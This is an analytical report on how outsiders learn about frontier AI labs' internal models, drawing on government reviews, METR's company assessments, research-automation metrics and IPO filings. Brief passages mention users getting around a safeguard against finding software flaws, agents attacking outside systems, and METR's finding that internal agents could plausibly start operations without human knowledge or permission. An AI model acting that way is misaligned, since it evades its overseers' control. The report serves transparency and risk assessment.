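Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how little the public learns even when testing takes place. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend exports of Fable and its related Mythos models. Officials believed that users could get around a safeguard meant to stop the model from finding software flaws. Anthropic replied that the workaround had turned up only minor flaws. The company had tested the model with the government before release and received approval, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to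 foreign military intelligence*. Published test results might have helped outsiders, who had to judge the dispute from a leaked letter, a company blog post and an anonymous source.

The White House completed a framework for the reviews by the start of August but hasn't published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose that a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in early September that his company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive".

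In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group ARI and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

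Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal agencies for the framework and related records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group wanted to know who took part, how the government selected companies and what law it relied on. A White House spokesperson replied that even where records are unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued*).

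On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found on the AI testing framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government withheld the records despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

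If Protect Democracy won in court, outsiders would learn how the reviews work, and might learn which models count as covered and which abilities officials test. Even a complete win wouldn't give forecasters any scores, because the group hasn't asked for the results of individual tests.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. The companies made four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes:

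1. to monitor the abilities and behaviour of their models "during training and deployment", and stop them from hacking into outside systems;
2. to give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. to have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the controls as well;
4. to appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

Monitoring during training would cover models long before their release, as well as models that are never released. But the companies did not commit to publishing the findings or giving them to the government. The auditors report to each company's own board. Starting in 2028, by contrast, developers in Illinois will have to publish redacted audit reports.

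The auditors' findings might not be comparable. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, though the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. If they agreed on shared tests and published the scores, forecasters would benefit more than from any of the audits. The companies also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law.

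On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around 1 February 2027. The report could include aggregated information on internal models, but the group has no known obligation to collect or publish any. As of early December, no other federal measure was known to require companies or agencies to publish test results.

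In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith". For now, people outside the government have to trust that the reviewers were thorough.

### How useful the published results are

Government evaluators can provide an independent check on company announcements because they run their own tests, often on versions without safeguards, and don't have a model to sell. If UK AISI and a developer both report strong hacking ability, a forecaster has more reason to believe the developer. Results from testing different companies' models on the same network are also easier to compare than scores on each company's preferred benchmarks.

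But the published figures are few, they usually arrive after a company has announced the model, and they mostly concern security. A model could become much better at breaking into networks without becoming equally good at designing experiments or managing a long research project. Forecasters of AI research automation would have to assume how these skills are related, because the published hacking results don't show it.

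Forecasters can reasonably use the results to check other data. Suppose METR's chart and the ECI show steady progress, but several new models suddenly complete "The Last Ones" almost every time. That could be an early sign of faster progress at long tasks, or developers may have concentrated on hacking. Forecasters would want a second test before revising their trend estimate. By July, the strongest public models completed the attack six or seven times out of ten, so evaluators may soon need a harder test to tell the best models apart.

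### GPT-6.1 Astra in government testing

If Biden's order and the proposed Commerce rule had still applied in 2026, OpenAI would probably have told the government about GPT-6.1 Astra during training or earlier. But if OpenAI made Astra by adding a relatively small amount of training to an existing model, that run might not have passed 10^26 operations. The proposed rule counted operations in a training run, whereas California's law explicitly adds the compute used for an earlier version of the model. Officials could still have asked about Astra if another of OpenAI's runs had triggered the quarterly notice.

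Under the voluntary arrangements, OpenAI could have submitted GPT-6.1 Astra to CAISI at any stage the two had agreed on. Trump's order suggests government access up to 30 days before release. For an October release, that access would have begun in September or early October, around the time OpenAI shelved the model. Officials may therefore have tested the model before OpenAI shelved it, or may never have received it, and nobody is required to tell the public which happened.

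Altman's comment in early September about submitting Astra evidently referred to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was then releasing, so it is not evidence that the government had tested the successor.

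## What companies and METR have published voluntarily about internal models

Some of the most detailed public information about internal models comes from documents that no law required, or that disclosed more than the law required. A few contain facts that regulators receive only in confidence, if at all, such as test scores for an unreleased model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April but didn't release it widely. METR added the result to its chart on 8 May, between five and ten weeks after the test. At the usual four-month doubling time, the best time horizon would have grown by 24 to 47 per cent over that period.

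Anthropic's staff used the model before the company announced it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". The statement doesn't include a date for this use. METR's test shows that the model existed by the end of March, but employees may have started using it well before then.

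METR estimated that Claude Mythos has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. A forecaster who had seen the result in March would have known earlier that the model had reached the limit of the test, but not how far beyond it the model was.

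Before releasing the model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and evidence of a large jump in hacking ability, which UK government testers examined themselves. It also reported that staff who used the model became four times as productive on average. These disclosures cover the model's capability and something about research automation, two of the five facts a forecaster would want.

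The law may have required some of this disclosure. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, had early access to the model. If any outsider used it for more than evaluation, Anthropic had probably deployed it as California's SB 53 defines the term, and so had to publish a transparency report. But SB 53 doesn't require general benchmark scores or a productivity figure.

### A score for an unreleased model

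In August 2026 Anthropic went further by publishing results for an unreleased model, called Model 2, in one of the Risk Reports it issues periodically under its own safety policy. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 per cent and Mythos 5, a later model, 50.3 per cent.

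None of the laws in California, New York or Illinois would have required Anthropic to publish that comparison. Forecasters can learn from it that a better model exists and roughly how much better it is on one test. But the test doesn't seem to track overall progress closely, since the later Mythos model scored lower than the earlier one.

The report covered events up to 15 July, so its information was about a month old when it came out. Model 2 finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Two more unreleased models finished later, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Those dates became public in November, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic. Forecasters learned of Model 4 within about two months of its training, while it was still internal.

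### How the companies measure research automation

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise Claude even when it leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a new version of the rating model could change the figure even if the research stayed the same.

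Forecasters can draw different conclusions from those two figures. A straight line from 1 to 26 per cent over six months would reach 50 per cent in February 2027. A logistic curve, the S-shape that adoption of a new technology often follows, would reach it in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

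OpenAI published a different set of measures in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026. The company wrote that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Most of its figures concern coding agents. In mid-August, the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked less than people did.

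OpenAI also measured results and found that agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks whose outcome it could determine. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though agents may not be the only cause, because OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025.

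The table shows how little these measures have in common.

| Company | Measure | Value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models rate the work |
| Anthropic | Productivity gain that staff report | 4x with Mythos Preview, about 12x with the best internal model in October | Staff are guessing |
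| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of agents | Over $600 in mid-August | It counts what agents use, not what they achieve |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 in mid-August | An hour of agent time may produce little or a lot |

Each company defines its own measures, chooses the method and collects the data, so a forecaster can't convert Anthropic's 26 per cent into OpenAI's 3.1 workdays or tell which company is ahead. Apparent contradictions may also come from differences in units. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal part of what its agents wrote, but it counted tokens (words or pieces of words), and an important decision can take very few of them.

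The productivity figures are especially weak evidence about the company as a whole. Suppose 45 per cent of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and AI can't shorten that wait. If AI makes everything else 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Employees could truthfully report a twelvefold gain in their own work while the project went only about twice as fast.

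### What outsiders did with OpenAI's data

On 5 October, Epoch AI published a trend in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, this use, measured at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch used breakpoint fits, which allow a trend's growth rate to change and estimate when it did. This avoids averaging the slow growth at the start of the year with the much faster growth later.

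Within a month, a company's blog post had become a data series that anyone could use in a forecast. But the trend is not a sound basis for long-range forecasts. If it continued for another year, spending would rise by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, and a researcher who used $600 a day would be using about $2.5 million a day. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they don't get more done. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than these figures rise, because other steps will become bottlenecks.

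Outsiders also looked in the data for signs of internal models. OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily spending rising slowly to about $150 in June, leveling off into July, then climbing steeply to roughly $600 by late August. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, guessed that the steep climb began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff had it for more than a month before customers did. OpenAI could have confirmed or corrected his guess by publishing the date employees got access.

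The post also contains a clue about how OpenAI divides its computing power. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra-class models. In the following week their allocation of chips for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent and made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. If A is the earlier Astra allocation and B the allocation to everything else:

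0.172 B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 A, so B ≈ 2.9 A

Astra-class models therefore used about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Their normal share may have been higher, since OpenAI had already limited training in July. The calculation also leaves out other kinds of training and the chips that serve customers. Even so, this is more information than any of the state laws would have made public about how OpenAI used its chips.

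### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had proposed assessing whole companies at regular intervals in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the result on 19 May as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The procedure had four steps:

1. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing.
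2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. It could ask METR to remove a fact or leave out the company's name.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to block it.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether another company took part and then left.

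METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

The assessment was scheduled by date, so it could include models that weren't close to release. METR argues in its *Progress Report March* (2026) that this approach works better for risks from misaligned AI than assessing a single model when it is released. It would also work better for forecasting if METR repeated the assessment often and published comparable scores.

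METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities, partly because it depends on good relations with them. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and noted only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A redacted benchmark score could matter a great deal to a forecaster even if it had little bearing on those conclusions.

METR gave forecasters a general description of what internal agents could do, but did not say which company's agents were best. When results were easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement. METR published these findings about nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

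METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By early December it wasn't known to have published a second report on the four companies, but it had completed a longer study of one of them.

### Trends with and without internal models

METR studied research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic gave it internal benchmark scores, data on training compute and about 15 interviews with important staff, among other things.

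METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress at its old pace in one year.

Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This shows that a trend fitted to public models can show less acceleration than one that includes internal models, a problem that had been hypothetical until now. The difference is well within METR's margin of error. But thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was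 a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the internal scores makes that argument much harder to defend.

METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Much of the evidence for AI's contribution remains secret. METR gave little weight to the company staff's estimates of a twelvefold productivity gain, which came from informal Slack polls.

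The 1.9 figure has three limitations. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than progress in research generally. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. METR studied only Anthropic, so it can't show whether other companies sped up by the same amount.

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially valuable and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was studying. His argument is strongest for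 the methods behind Anthropic's speed-up, because an unnamed model's score, published late, would help a competitor much less.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A newer arrangement may leave companies with less control over what evaluators publish. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI promised something similar. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly as the company's own risk assessment teams do, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

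Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As at level 2 |

METR is the only evaluator at level 3. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at level 1 and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

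Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticise those redactions in public without revealing what they cover. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the categories Anthropic can redact include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

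It isn't clear whether METR could publish a model's training compute or the date employees first used it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. If Anthropic can redact such information, forecasters will get better-informed judgements but few new numbers.

Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, reported that in negotiations over the terms, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on. On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose the limits on their access. Anthropic announced the arrangement the next day.

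McCandlish wrote that the November assessment had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions aren't a fair test of the new terms.

### Are companies becoming more open?

More information about research automation doesn't mean that companies have become more open in general. Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions measure openness with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index gives a developer one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, for example by disclosing how much compute it used to train its main model.

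The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Developers were particularly secretive about training data, training compute and how people used their models. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so part of the fall may be due to a harder test and a different group of companies.

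The index mostly concerns released models, and this edition predates everything Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 about research automation. But it shows that voluntary disclosure can decline. For example, companies once published their training compute fairly often, but trackers now usually have to estimate it.

### Legal pressure or self-interest?

The law doesn't directly require most of these disclosures. No law in California, New York or Illinois requires a company to tell the public how much of its research AI performs, and the EU's code of practice calls for this information only in confidence. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about their internal models.

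The prospect of new laws may have mattered more. OpenAI published its research figures in September, less than two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress" towards recursive self-improvement. A company that expects such a requirement has an incentive to publish its own measures first, because lawmakers may adopt them. OpenAI says it hopes to encourage a norm of disclosure and shared measurement standards.

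METR proposed its company assessments in November 2025 and carried out the first in February and March, so the summer's incidents can't explain its work. McCandlish says that Anthropic began the process behind the November report earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. In this case, the initiative came largely from an evaluator that wanted access and a company willing to give it.

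Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything, and that evaluators can review sensitive material on the public's behalf. That is a reasonable argument for giving METR access, but Anthropic also benefits when customers and politicians trust it. It was preparing to go public when METR published findings that portrayed the company as unusually open and as improving its models very quickly. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

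Reputation and the expectation of regulation therefore seem to explain what companies publish about internal models better than any existing legal duty does. This matters to forecasters who want to rely on the data, because a company could stop publishing a data series when it becomes embarrassing or useful to a rival. A mandate could keep a series going and cover companies that would rather publish nothing. Current mandates do this for frameworks and transparency reports, but not for the figures that forecasters have found most useful.

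### What companies leave out

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August Risk Report. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

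METR wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, which outsiders could have learned only from an evaluator who had read both versions. The public statement wasn't false, however, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

Forecasters can't apply a fixed discount to what companies publish, because companies don't always err in the same direction. A developer may want to look fast when it is seeking investment and slow when it is trying to reassure regulators, and Anthropic had reasons to do both in the same year.

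An earlier Risk Report had a weakness that was easier for outsiders to see, because Anthropic had disclosed what evidence it relied on. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim.

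OpenAI's data has gaps too, since its charts of success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to judge, their real success rate is lower than the charts show. Forecasters can allow for this exclusion because OpenAI disclosed it, but they can't allow for measures that the company tried and decided not to publish.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Model 2

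Forecasters know the month in which Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 finished training and its score on a test also given to two earlier models. They don't know when OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra finished training, and they have no comparable score for it.

OpenAI's September post reports computing power for "Astra-class" models as a group, and its charts end in August. GPT-6.1 Astra may account for some of that computing power, but the data don't show how much, or whether the model was running at all.

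OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra's faults to the Wall Street Journal, and its description is more informative about behaviour than Model 2's single score. But OpenAI gave it only after deciding not to sell the model, and no outside evaluator is known to have confirmed it.

METR could ask to test GPT-6.1 Astra if it repeats its Frontier Risk Report with OpenAI. For the first report, METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, and OpenAI may have a model more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra. Even if METR did test GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could ask it to leave the model's name out of the public report.

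## Company filings to investors

American securities law also requires AI companies to disclose facts about themselves, but to the public instead of a government office. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for investors. Once listed, it must report on a fixed schedule and have outside auditors check its annual accounts.

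A false statement can also cost a company much more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Investors who lose money can sue a company over a materially false registration statement. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, so such claims could total billions of dollars.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, reviews registration statements but doesn't vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The disclosure rules exist to help investors judge a business, so companies have to explain their costs, contracts and risks, but they don't have to publish benchmark scores.

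### Who has filed

| Developer | Position in early December 2026 | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Its parent, SpaceX, listed in June | SpaceX's registration statement |
| Anthropic | Listed on 19 November | Its registration statement and amendments |
| OpenAI | Gave the SEC a confidential draft by June | Nothing from the draft |
| Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs | Divisions of listed companies | Accounts for the whole parent company |

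Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had already listed in Hong Kong in January, and their prospectuses also reported research spending.

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest public view of what a frontier developer spends, because the company does little besides build and sell AI models. Alphabet's and Meta's accounts are less useful to forecasters because they combine the AI laboratories with advertising and, at Alphabet, search and cloud computing.

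### Anthropic's computing bill

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. The total includes cloud fees, data centre costs, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | About $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
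| Second quarter of 2026 | About $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion |

The half-year totals come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the latest quarter's figure comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The figure for late 2025 is the remainder of that year's $7.3 billion total. The Wall Street Journal took that total from the draft prospectus, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the Journal. The split between the first two quarters of 2026 follows from Anthropic's statement that it earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter.

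Anthropic's spending nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but its computing power probably grew less. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion, about half of the total, on short-term compute, which it says costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A forecaster who treated spending as a direct measure of computing power would overestimate the growth.

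Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 looked too small for the power capacity in OpenAI's memo. The prospectus figure of $7.3 billion is still only about 45 per cent of OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion. But Anthropic's spending doubled from the first half of the year to the second, which is consistent with it adding much of its capacity late in the year.

The prospectus also shows roughly how Anthropic divides its computing power between research and customers, a breakdown that no AI disclosure law requires companies to publish. Tom's Hardware reports that serving paying customers made up at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. It estimates that free access to Claude made up to another 7 per cent. That leaves at least 66 per cent for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

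That 66 per cent could include final training runs, failed experiments and employees' use of Claude for tasks such as drafting emails. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and at least one other laboratory use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A forecaster who counted all of Anthropic's share as final training runs would therefore greatly overestimate the size of its models.

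### Contracts for future computing

Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. It left this total blank in its first public prospectus on 26 October and filled it in a week later. Before then, MarketWatch estimated a total of up to $807 billion from the individual contracts. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion, based on a confidential draft. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, the two estimates weren't directly comparable because they covered different things.

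A forecast of the next few years depends more on when the payments are due than on their total. Half of the total, $447.5 billion, is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The 12-month figure, which excludes any further short-term rentals, is about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

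Some of these plans could still change. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Its contracts with Google and Amazon are much harder to leave, and it owes them minimum payments even if it doesn't use the chips.

### From dollars to chips

Anthropic doesn't publish the number of chips it uses or their power in gigawatts, so outsiders have to estimate its computing power from its spending. If S is the spending, p the price of one chip for an hour and h the number of hours in the period, the number of chips is:

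N = S / (p × h)

For the third quarter of 2026, S is $9.9 billion and h is 2,208 hours. The price is uncertain, but other companies' figures suggest low and high values for it.

The low value comes from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the company's power capacity that OpenAI went from 386,000 H100 equivalents to 1.74 million during that year. If growth was a constant percentage rate, the average was about 900,000, and the price was roughly $2 per H100 equivalent per hour.

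The high value comes from Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the deal covered all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Dividing the payment by Colossus 1's chips alone gives $5.70 per H100 equivalent per hour. The real price must have been lower, because the payment also covered chips in Colossus 2.

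| Assumed price per H100-equivalent hour | Average number in the third quarter |
|---|---|
| $2.00 for everything | 2.2 million |
| $5.70 for the short-term compute, $2.00 for the rest | 1.5 million |
| $5.70 for everything | 0.8 million |

The highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. The range includes Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic in December 2025, 1.19 million, so the calculation alone can't show that the company's computing power grew. It almost certainly did, because Anthropic kept adding capacity during the year, which makes the lowest estimate the least likely.

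The calculation also assumes that the whole bill was for chips at these prices. Epoch AI reports that rental prices had risen by around 30 per cent by May 2026, and raising the $2 price by that much would cut the highest estimate to 1.7 million. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic, so they may charge it different prices from other customers.

Even an exact number of chips would give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Suppose Anthropic had 1.5 million H100 equivalents and used two-thirds of them for research. At 40 per cent utilisation, those research chips could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a quarter, some 30 times California's threshold for a frontier model. The largest training run could have used most of those operations or very few of them.

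### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus how heavily it relies on Claude. It valued its internal use at the prices it charges customers and found that this value passed its monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

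Doubling every month for eight months gives a factor of 256, so Anthropic's internal use grew about as fast as OpenAI researchers' recent use of coding agents. Both companies measured use at customer prices, which makes this one of the few comparisons between them that forecasters can attempt. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counted the whole company's use, not just researchers', and may have started from a low base in January.

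Valuing internal use at customer prices also overstates its cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. If internal use costs about as much to run as customer use, internal use valued at $100 million would take about $15 million of computing.

Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't define a "contribution" or say how much of the code was used without human changes. Anthropic also sells a coding agent, so the figure serves as advertising.

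Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that outsiders had not verified several of its operating metrics, which come from internal systems. The third-quarter accounts are also unaudited. Forecasters can therefore have more confidence in Anthropic's audited figures for past spending than in its claims about AI research automation.

### Models still in training

SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that Grok 5, an unreleased model, "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 20 May 2026). None of the state laws would have required it to tell the public that. SpaceX mentioned the model as an example of how it uses its data centres and did not say how capable the model was.

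The same passage disclosed Anthropic's rental payments, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. Forecasters can therefore learn about a private company from its suppliers' filings, though the information can go out of date quickly. By October, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once it received the full capacity in December, two and a half times the amount in SpaceX's filing.

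On 2 November, Anthropic added a more direct warning about its future models. According to Rijo, the company told investors that its internal estimates and expectations for those models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Three days later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

This is stronger language than Anthropic used in its public Risk Report in August, which METR thought understated the acceleration. Progress had continued since then, but the document's purpose also affects its wording. Investors can sue if a company leaves out an important risk, so companies have reason to list even unlikely ones. Forecasters should therefore not treat "may imminently" as a neutral estimate. Anthropic also didn't attach a model's name, a date or a probability to it.

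### OpenAI's confidential draft

A company can send the SEC a draft registration statement confidentially and revise it in response to the regulator's comments. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must publish the statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If it gives no presentations, it must publish them at least 15 days before the date it wants the registration to take effect.

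Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on 1 June and published its prospectus 147 days later, on 26 October. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 2.3 in that time.

The public will have to wait longer for OpenAI's filing. The company announced in June that it had filed a draft but hadn't decided when to list, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing in 2026. If OpenAI drops its plan to list, it may never have to publish the drafts.

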